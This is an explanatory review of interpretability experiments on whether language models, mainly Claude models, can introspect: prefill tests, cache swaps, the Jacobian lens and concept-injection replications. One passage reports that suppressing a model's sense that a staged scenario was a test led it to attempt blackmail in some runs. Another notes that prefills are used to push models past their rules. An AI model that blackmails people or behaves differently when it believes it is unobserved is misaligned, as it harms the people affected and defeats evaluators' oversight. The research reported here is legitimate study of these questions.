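In the prefill experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Instead of letting Claude answer, Lindsey filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread," and then asked whether Claude had said it on purpose or by accident. Claude usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

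The model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" was a likely response, or by checking what it had been about to say, which the cache may still hold. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added a concept vector for bread to the activations for the sentence, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its intended answer.

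Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the word accidental, using another Claude model as judge. For comparison, some trials had no planted concept, and others had an unrelated one to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The effect depended on planting the matching concept. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, since the injection might have overwritten what it read.

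The timing also mattered. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread after the prefilled word, during the question about whether the model had meant to say it, there was no similar effect. This control matters because having the concept active during the answer could be enough to make "bread" seem a reasonable thing to have said. The result suggests that the model treats the word as planned only if the concept was present before the word.

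The effect was strongest when the concept was planted slightly more than halfway up the network. Planting it about two-thirds of the way up had no effect on this task, although that depth worked best when Lindsey asked models to report planted thoughts. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, but many other Claude models showed some effect.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. It made up these reasons, since the concept was there only because Lindsey had planted it. The model confidently gave a plausible reason in one example, but its reason in the bread example was so strained that it backed away from it. Nisbett and Wilson's students similarly knew what had come to mind and made up why. Even the model's claim to have meant "bread" was wrong about who wrote the word, although the claim depended on a real internal state.

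The experiment is good evidence that some models use stored activations when they judge their own output, but weaker evidence that they look up a finished intention. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between working everything out again from the raw text and reading off a completed prediction. The planted vector may have changed what the model took the sentence to be about, and the model may then have worked out a likely answer from that reading. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, because a model can keep the exact words while interpreting them differently.

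### A consistency check

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the same question without concept vectors, using the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and say why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is," the model usually said that someone had. Haggis is a reasonable answer, so the words alone are little evidence that someone else wrote them. The model seems to have compared haggis with what it would have chosen.

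They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the visible text unchanged. In the five subjects where the model reliably noticed prefills, it had put the probability of a prefill between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the stored request about haggis could also make it report a prefill that had never happened. Similar swaps had this effect at some point in the answer in all eight subjects.

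The swap worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model seems to compare the answer with the stored request only when it has to give a verdict. They call what it finds in the cache a cached intention. But the swapped entries also contain the user's question, so the model may accept an answer about haggis because the cache now records a question about haggis. The swap shows that the verdict depends on the cache, but not whether the model is using a stored plan or its memory of what the user wanted.

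Neither experiment requires the model to have a general view of its own thoughts. Lindsey suggests a simpler mechanism, in which an attention head compares the word in the reply with the word the model had been about to produce. The reply supplies the query and the earlier activations supply the key. The model then says it meant the word if the two match well, and calls it an accident if they don't. Such a head would not reveal what else the model had been thinking about. It would still be useful, because information about how predictable the recent text was helps a model predict what comes next, and because people often use prefills to get a model to break its rules.

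Some evidence suggests that models have several narrow checks of this kind. Lindsey's prefill effect peaked at a different layer from the reporting of planted thoughts. Llama also has an internal signal for how surprising each new token is, which affects how confident its next predictions are, but its detection of prefills does not appear to rely on this signal. When Asvin G. and Lindsey kept only the part of the swap's effect that ran through the signal, the verdict did not change, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. A check of this kind may also not meet Lindsey's metacognitive condition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes representing one's own state from merely being sensitive to something irregular, and detecting a mismatch between a word and a prediction could be only the latter.

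### Conversations from somewhere else

Kind proposed a stricter test of introspection, in which models with different internal states must give correspondingly different answers to the same prompt. The prefill experiment comes close to meeting this standard, since planting the concept changed the answers while the text stayed the same. A model with this ability might also detect when someone has swapped its conversation for another model's, because the text would not match its own predictions.

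Newer models sometimes notice when text they didn't write is presented as their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected everyday preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of a question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of its previous text. Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference while still claiming the inserted text as its own.

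A model can correctly answer "not me" without remembering its earlier predictions. Wang and colleagues found that models flagged text as foreign mainly because its style was unfamiliar, and an outside reader who knew the model's style could use the same clue. Reloading a conversation can also add clues. In one set of tests, the reloading software had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence about who had written the text, and removing them changed its verdicts substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything in a set of programming transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

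## Asking a model to think of something and then name it

To find out whether a model had tennis in mind, a researcher would have to read its choice before the answer appears, then change that choice inside the network and see whether the answer changes too. Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did both in July 2026, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

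### Turning an activation into a list of words

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes an activation from partway up the network and lists the words that it disposes the model to say, either next or later in the text. To build it, they measured how a very small change to an activation carries through to the top of the network. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. Nudging it alters the residual stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix holds the sizes of all these effects, and J(ℓ) is its average:

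J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

The average runs over token positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues then apply W, the model's own matrix for turning final-layer activations into logits:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The "norm" step is the rescaling that the model itself performs before it computes logits. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and sorting these numbers gives the list of words.

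An activation might raise the chance of a word for reasons specific to one passage. Averaging over many passages removes most of these effects and leaves the general tendency to produce the word. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies W directly to the activation. It gives similar lists near the top of the network, but its lists become unreadable sooner toward the earlier layers.

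Each token in the model's vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the matching row of W · J(ℓ). The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most about 25 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

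The lists start to make sense a little over a third of the way up the network, and in the last few layers they mostly show the word the model is about to write. Each entry is a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black." A list containing "spider," "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. A researcher can use the lens to check a report such as "Tennis," but can hardly use it to check one such as "I was wondering whether tennis was too obvious."

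### Swapping soccer for rugby

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, countries or animals, and then name it in one word. They read the lens at the colon just before the answer. In the sport example, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output, and the model answered "Soccer." Across the categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model's logits, especially in later layers.

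This match could be trivial, because just before an answer the network is busy preparing it. So Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the model's own choice and for a replacement. They first work out how much of each vector the activation h contains, then exchange the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two amounts that best reproduce h, and σ exchanges them.

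Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the vectors for soccer and rugby were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap, as expected for two sports. The activation h = (5.6, 0.8) is then 5 parts soccer and 1 part rugby, since 5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8), so c = (5, 1). Exchanging the amounts gives (1, 5), a change of (−4, 4). The swap therefore adds −4 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 3.2), and the new activation is (4, 4). Before the swap, the activation scored 5.6 against the soccer vector and 4 against the rugby vector (multiplying matching numbers and adding the results). Afterwards it scores 4 and 5.6. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the swap doesn't change the part of it that is perpendicular to both vectors.

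After the swap, the model reported that the sport it had thought of was rugby. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen replacements from each category, always outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement rose into the top five in 88% of trials.

The answer clearly depends on the state that the swap altered, as Lindsey's grounding condition requires. But the 88% is less surprising than it looks, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely. Strengthening the one for "Rugby" should therefore favour "Rugby" even in a network with nothing we would call a thought. Gurnee and colleagues also made the swap at every token position, so the result does not show whether the model had selected soccer when it read the request or only when it reached the colon.

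In a smaller test of timing, the user asked the model in seven prompts to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item that the post-trained model eventually named was already at or near the top of the lens ranking while the model was still processing the user's message. In the base model it typically was not. The sample is small, but the result fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

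### The small part of a concept that reaches the report

The model might also represent rugby outside the J-space, in a form that could produce the report just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it replied to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, which was a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

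They repeated the swap with each part, scaling both to the same size so that only the direction differed. The J-space part put the replacement among the top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Even that 5% might have come through the J-space, if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it back in. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every position and layer, to their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect fell to zero.

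The definition of the lens guarantees some of this difference too, because removing the directions that push towards words should leave something that pushes towards them only weakly. But the J-lens captures only the average effects of tiny changes, so a later layer could have detected rugby in the other 93% and named it by a route that the average missed. The clamped runs show that no such route mattered here. When the model names its sport, it uses a small fraction of what it represents about that sport.

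### Planting a word in the question

In the category test, the model is about to say the word anyway. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at concepts that the model was not about to say. In a version of the concept injection test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They prefilled the start of its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought.

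When nothing was planted, the model was most likely to name "elephant." The lens ranked "elephant" high at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. A report of a planted elephant would have been false, but it may have drawn on something in the model's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning," to the activations for the user's message. The model named the planted concept on most trials. It wrote "lightning" only where the sentence called for the name of the thought. If the vector had simply made the model more likely to say the word, it would have raised the word's probability throughout the reply. Splitting the concept vectors gave much the same result as before. The J-space part worked nearly as well as the pure J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, and clamping removed nearly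 all of those.

The planted word reached the answer through attention. In the layers where the lens is readable, Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space content to later token positions. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported the planted concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. This path stays inside the network, so the reports meet Lindsey's internality condition as well.

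They do not clearly meet the metacognitive one, because the model may again only be saying a word that was already active. The claim of detection came from the prefill, not the model, so the test does not show whether the model noticed anything.

### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

People can keep a thought in mind while doing something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether Claude models have a similar ability. Lindsey told the models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it, and measured how closely the activations for the sentence resembled a concept vector for aquariums. The resemblance was stronger when the models were told to think about aquariums, but in both cases it was above the level for unrelated words. Promising the model a reward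 for thinking about the word had a similar effect. In some of the more capable models, the concept had faded by the last layer, so it did little to make the model write the word.

The experiment is limited as evidence about self-reports because Lindsey never asked the models what they had been thinking about. It tests their control over a state rather than their knowledge of it. The similarity score also shows only that a concept is active, not what the model is doing with it. Both instructions also contain the word "aquariums," and just reading a word activates the concept.

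Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to see more of what the model was representing. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall," and read the lens output partway through "crookedly." "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. Some layers also showed "thoughts," "imagine" and "focused." In the last layers, the output switched to the rest of the word "crookedly."

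The researchers also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same point in "crookedly," the lens showed "arithmetic" in the lower layers, then "nine," then "seven." Neither number was in the instruction, so the model must have been calculating. Someone reading only the copied sentence would have seen no sign of this.

Over many trials, when a model was told to think about something, that target often reached the top of the lens, and more often in larger models. With no instruction, it almost never did. Telling a model to ignore the target made the target appear much less often than telling the model to think about it, but still more often than not mentioning it. People told not to think of a white bear also have trouble keeping it out of their thoughts.

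A further control condition weakens the claim that the model is obeying the instruction. When Gurnee and colleagues only mentioned the target in the prompt, it appeared almost as often as when they told the model to focus on it. Telling the model "Do not think about X" had about the same effect as mentioning X. The target appeared much less often only when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. Much of what Lindsey measured in the aquarium experiment could likewise have come from the word alone. Better evidence of control is that calling something irrelevant suppresses it, and that the model carries out a calculation on request.

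The model's control also seems limited to the label, in that imagining something seems to make the word available without changing how the model reads the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed it JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. "Python" rose in the lens, but a separate measure of how the model represented the code outside the J-space hardly changed, whereas real Python code changed it a lot. Similar instructions about tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same pattern.

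The model held two concepts at once more easily than a concept and a sum. When it was told to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared in the lens at the same token, about as often as chance would predict. When one of the two tasks was the sum, the concept and the answer almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer appeared somewhere in the copied sentence on 72% of trials instead of 95%.

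One result hints that the model detects its own failure to suppress a thought. When Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, the lens showed "bridge" and "damn." Across 40 such concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. This looks like the second-order representation that Lindsey's metacognitive condition requires. But as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, they have not shown that the failure causes these words. The instruction itself might evoke the idea of failure, whether or not the model follows it.

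None of these tests includes a report from the model afterwards. A correct report such as "I was thinking about citrus" would be weak evidence of introspection, because the model could take the answer from the instruction. Asking which fruit came to mind would be more informative. If the model answered "orange" when the lens had shown "orange," and "lemon" after a swap, its answers would contain information that isn't in the transcript.

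### How like a human workspace it is

Gurnee and colleagues chose their tests with global workspace theory in mind. According to this theory of consciousness, most of the brain's specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. They argue that the J-space does a similar job, but take no position on whether the model feels anything.

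Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including one from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory's best-known account of the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* calls the work a landmark but points out that reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture." The model's ability to report what is in its J-space is therefore close to a premise. In their view, the discovery is that the same representations are also available for flexible reasoning.

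Their objections concern how far the likeness goes. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace all at once, which they call ignition, and they found no proof of this in the first draft. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the lower layers the activations changed gradually with the blend, but from just over a third of the way up they settled on one country or the other. This matters for self-reports because a model that settles on one interpretation has something definite to name.

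Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts were too many for a workspace, because people hold about three or four items in working memory. Many of the 25 were aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all layers, and one or two at any single layer.

The brain and transformers still differ in recurrence. The brain sustains a thought by passing activity around in loops, whereas a transformer passes activity up through its layers once per token. A model that "holds" citrus fruits in mind while copying a sentence probably brings them back at each token by attending to the earlier text, so it does not need to sustain the thought between tokens.

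The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much harsher. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* argues that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most requirements for a global workspace beyond those that come naturally with reportability, and that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues accept the point about the logit lens, but they found that J-lens vectors identify hidden steps of reasoning more reliably and have larger effects when changed. The name "workspace" matters less here than whether the words in the J-space take part in the model's thinking.

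### Whether a lens built from speech can reveal thought

The J-lens finds whatever makes a model say a word. If J-space content did nothing except make certain words more likely to be output, a match between the lens and the report would show only that the model said a word it was already disposed to say. Reports would track thought only if the model also used the same content for something besides choosing words to say.

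The clearest evidence that it does comes from an experiment inspired by Dehaene and Naccache. The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was then told to name either that country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vector for the implied country, in this case France. Removing it in the upper layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the vector pushes the model towards saying the word. Removing it in the lower part of the readable range didn't affect the model's ability to name France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. In those layers, the model apparently used the vector to avoid saying the word.

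In other tests, the model uses a concept without saying it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before the answer. Swapping the spider vector for the ant vector changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps made the expected new answer Sonnet 4.5's first choice 70% of the time. In a test that split the hidden concept as before, the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of trials. The remainder changed it on 28%, or 6% with clamping. The remainder has a larger effect here than it had on reports, but again mostly through the J-space.

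Neel Nanda, a Google researcher, found this kind of evidence the most convincing in another of the invited commentaries, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for the intermediate steps of a computation and regards the J-lens as a rough way to access it that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. Nanda also considers a simpler explanation of the swaps. The vectors for France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness," so that swapping France for another country changes the capital directly, without intermediate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this and found that swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use the hidden step before it has the answer.

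That check failed in the one replication Nanda describes. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. On chained factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions simple enough for Qwen relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The tests on poetry and arithmetic also failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The category swap had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the team had moderate success in getting the model to hold a thought on request. The evidence that reports and reasoning share a store is therefore strong for Claude but limited for other models.

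Nanda also warns about experiments in which the model writes at length after the change. In one of them, Gurnee and colleagues removed vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model worked through a staged scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone. The model then said far less often that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The removal may only have stopped the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The soccer swap may have a similar problem, since its only result is that the model wrote the word the swap strengthened. This concern is much weaker for the spider swap, because the model answered "6", which is not the word the swap strengthened.

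Even in Claude, the J-space holds only some of the information that guides the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French." The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its report and reasoning relied on the J-space, while its writing relied on other information, which the report no longer described correctly.

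A model may also put information it is already using into a reportable form only because someone asks about it. When the model continues a passage with lines of even width, it must track how many characters each line has, yet no number appears in the lens. When someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear at many positions in the same passage, and swapping them changes the answer.

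## Planting a thought and asking whether the model noticed

In Gurnee and colleagues' "lightning" test, a prefill stated that the model had detected a thought, and the model only had to name it. A harder test requires the model to say correctly whether there is a thought to detect. With a model's ordinary thoughts, its answers can't be checked, because nobody can say for certain what it was thinking. But an experimenter who plants a thought knows whether it is there, what it is about and at which word it began.

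Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs worked similarly, but "ocean-moon" swayed only some of the students who said "Tide," and the experimenters could only estimate how many. A researcher who adds a vector to a network's activations knows the right answer on every trial, but knows less about what the vector means to the model. A vector built to represent bread may carry other meanings too, as Lindsey acknowledges.

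### How the injection works

In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the user tells the model that they study the inner workings of networks like it, can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and will do so on half of the trials. After the model gives a stock "Ok", the user begins Trial 1 by asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

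Lindsey built the vector for bread much as Gurnee and colleagues built their concept vectors, from the request "Tell me about bread" minus the average for 100 other words. The subtraction removes what all such requests share, such as the fact that a user wants information, and leaves what is particular to bread:

v(ℓ) = a(ℓ, bread) − average of a(ℓ, w) over 100 other words w

Here a(ℓ, w) is the activation at layer ℓ for the word w. The injection adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream h at the same layer:

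h_new(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + α · v(ℓ), for every token position t from the line break before "Trial 1" onward

The number α is the strength of the injection. At a strength of 1, the injection adds the difference in activations between the original "bread" request and the average request, and at 2 it adds twice that difference. Other researchers first scale the vector to a length of 1, so their strengths aren't comparable with Lindsey's. The injection stays on while the model writes its answer, and much of the later dispute depends on this detail.

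Lindsey used 50 words, including "dust" and "silver," and tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the network, with 50 trials for each combination. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept, with the claim coming no later than the name. If the model writes "bread" before claiming to detect an injected thought, it may have just noticed the odd word in its own reply, as any reader could.

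### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. That is about ten successes in the 50 trials run per setting, and this setting was picked because it scored highest, so the figure may be somewhat too high. The result held up in a further test. Lindsey worried that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming a detection was the easiest way to raise the subject. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now bring up bread either way, and it still claimed a detection on 18% of 50 trials.

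When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models (the versions that Anthropic released to customers) made no false claims in 100 trials. The true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would give 100 correct denials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but rates much above 3% are unlikely. A 3% rate is low enough to show that the 20% detection rate is not guesswork, but too high for practical use. If one conversation in a hundred contained a foreign thought, and a model caught 20% of them with a false-positive rate of 3%, only about 6% of its alarms would be right.

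The success rate peaked sharply about two thirds of the way up the network. Lindsey built and injected each vector at the same layer, so the peak could mean that this layer represents concepts well, or that the layers above it can respond to them well.

Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At low strength the model usually denied detecting anything, and some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were enough for others. Some denials revealed the concept. With "ocean" injected, the model reported no injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. At high strength the model showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage." It mistook the concept for something in front of it, reporting a faint speck of dust, or lost its sense of identity, saying that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At even higher strengths it produced garbled text. Injections in later layers sometimes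 led the model to deny a thought, use the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then correct itself. This failed the test because the model could infer the concept from what it had already written.

Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect, but famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs all produced some successes. Random vectors worked less well. The model detected none until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected 9 in 100. At strength 4, concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as ordinary ones. Neither kind has a known meaning, and the words the model reported for them ("mirror," "Pennsylvania") followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up but may still have detected the injection. If it did, it can detect a disturbance that has no particular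 meaning.

Base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none named planted concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Post-training therefore seems to matter a great deal, but its effect varies. Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to refuse as little as possible, and some raised many false alarms while others did well.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. In one of them, the model described concert halls and amphitheaters layered within its processing.

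Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of what its current models can do. The more recent evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

### Telling a planted thought from a text

The vectors come from a model's response to text, so injecting one might make the model respond as if it had read the word "bread." To check this, Lindsey showed the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept only over that sentence's tokens. Depending on the prompt, the model then had to either say what word it thought about when it read the line or repeat the line.

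The model had to repeat the sentence exactly. To grade the word, a second model received the answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and picked the word closest to the answer. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Every Claude model passed both parts far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was the same as in the detection experiment.

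The injected concept therefore does not overwrite the text, and the model can retrieve either one depending on what the user asks for. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because lower layers stay close to the input text and higher ones hold more abstract content, so the two requests may use attention heads that read from different layers. The result is also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately. Asking for a word also lets the vector produce the answer directly, unlike asking whether there is a thought at all. The experiment is better evidence that a planted thought differs from a hallucinated word in the input than that the model knows it is having a planted thought.

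### Repeating the experiment on open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the largest replication, using 821 concepts and two of the biggest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injected concept on 53.9% of trials at the best layer and Llama on 31.7%, with both rates falling to about 4% at the worst layer. Neither model named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer. These figures are higher because they exclude incoherent replies. Without an injection, Qwen made no false claims in 30 trials and Llama made none in 50, though so few trials would often miss a false-positive rate of 5%.

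The gap between detecting and naming led them to argue that the models sense that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports another attempt on the same Llama model, with no successes by Lindsey's standard in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 trials without injection. At low injection strengths the model wrote coherently but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. Unlike in Opus, no intermediate strength produced a coherent response that named the concept. The author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training.

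The two results conflict less than they seem to. The failed attempt copied Lindsey's choice of depth and injected at layers 70 to 100 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama in the first third of the network and very low rates in the later part. The failed attempt also used only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, on a compressed copy of the model, as its author points out. The failure shows that Lindsey's best setting for Claude does not carry over to Llama, but it is weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability.

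### Whether injection just makes the model say "yes"

A much simpler explanation is that the model can appear to detect and correctly identify an injected thought without monitoring its internal state. When asked whether it has an injected thought, a model is normally confident that it doesn't. Adding a large vector disturbs the network and may make the model less confident in all its answers, including this one, so that it sometimes answers "yes." It then has to name a thought, and because the vector is still active, "bread" is the most likely word.

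Lindsey anticipated this and injected the same vectors while asking 20 other questions whose correct answer was no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rest were about the model, such as whether it gets tired or has a special interest in fruits. At the strength used in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 said "yes" no more often than it did without the injection.

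In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet questioned whether a model that reports an injected thought has actually noticed it. Godet injected a vector for capital letters into Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and asked either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Instead of counting answers, Godet recorded the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No." As the injection strength rose, the difference rose for both questions, and it followed the same pattern from layer to layer. At some strengths the model said "yes" to the injected thought and "no" to the sum, as an introspective model should, but only because the first question had started closer to the point where the answer changes to "yes." A reader who repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models got mixed results. For some concepts the two questions moved together, while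 for others, such as "logic," only the answer to the injection question changed to "yes."

The logits matter because a count of answers can hide a large shift. Let d be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no." Leaving other words aside, the chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a model starts at d = −6 on the question about injected thoughts and at d = −12 on whether the Earth is flat. It says "yes" about 0.25% of the time to the first and practically never to the second. If an injection then adds 5 to both, the first rises to −1, where the model says "yes" 27% of the time, and the second rises to −7, where it says "yes" less than once in a thousand. Someone counting answers would find a large effect on introspection and none on the control, even though the injection raised d by the same amount for both.

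*Introspection or entropy?* applies this reasoning to 14 open-weight models from five families. Its author injected 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths, and measured how far each injection moved d on the detection question and on factual questions. If models detect injections, d should move further on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013 logits, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it varied widely between models. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, d moved 4.14 logits further on the detection question than on the factual ones, and in one with 32 billion it moved 2.83 logits less.

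According to the post, injection mainly makes the model less certain rather than pushing its answers towards "yes." The more firmly a model had said "no" to a question, the further injection moved it towards "yes." To test this, the author reversed the questions, asking whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial with no injection. A simple bias towards "yes" should have made the "yes" answers firmer, whereas growing uncertainty should have moved them towards "no." Several models' factual answers did move towards "no," but others moved the opposite way, and answers to the control-trial question were erratic. The pattern became clear only when the author pooled the models and sorted the questions by their starting values, which showed that large differences between "yes" and "no" tended to shrink in both directions.

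The post's last experiment tests whether a model knows which thought it is having. The author injected "masquerades" and asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more readily when the concept in the question matched the one injected. The post takes this as evidence that the reports fail two of Lindsey's conditions, internality and metacognitive representation. That conclusion is too strong, because Lindsey's conditions allow a model to register only some property of a thought, such as that it is out of place. A model that detected a disturbance without knowing its content would fail this test just as a merely confused model would.

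The post and Lindsey's paper disagree partly because they measure different things. The post is right that the logits can shift even when the number of "yes" answers stays the same. But some of Lindsey's control questions were less one-sided than whether the Earth is flat. A model could be quite unsure whether ordinary household fires can destroy diamonds, or whether it has an interest in fruits, so a general shift of several logits should have changed some of those answers. The two also tested different models. A reply to a comment on the failed Llama replication points out that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

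A fairer control would use questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts in wording and in how firmly the model initially denies them. Lederman and Mahowald came closest. They kept the story about a researcher who alters networks, but asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, whether it now felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its apparent detections there are weak evidence of introspection. At one of the better layers, and at the highest strength, it said it felt it had hands 29% of the time and accepted the story about the cow 16% of the time, but it claimed an injected thought more often than either. Willingness to agree with strange suggestions therefore explains only part of the effect in Qwen.

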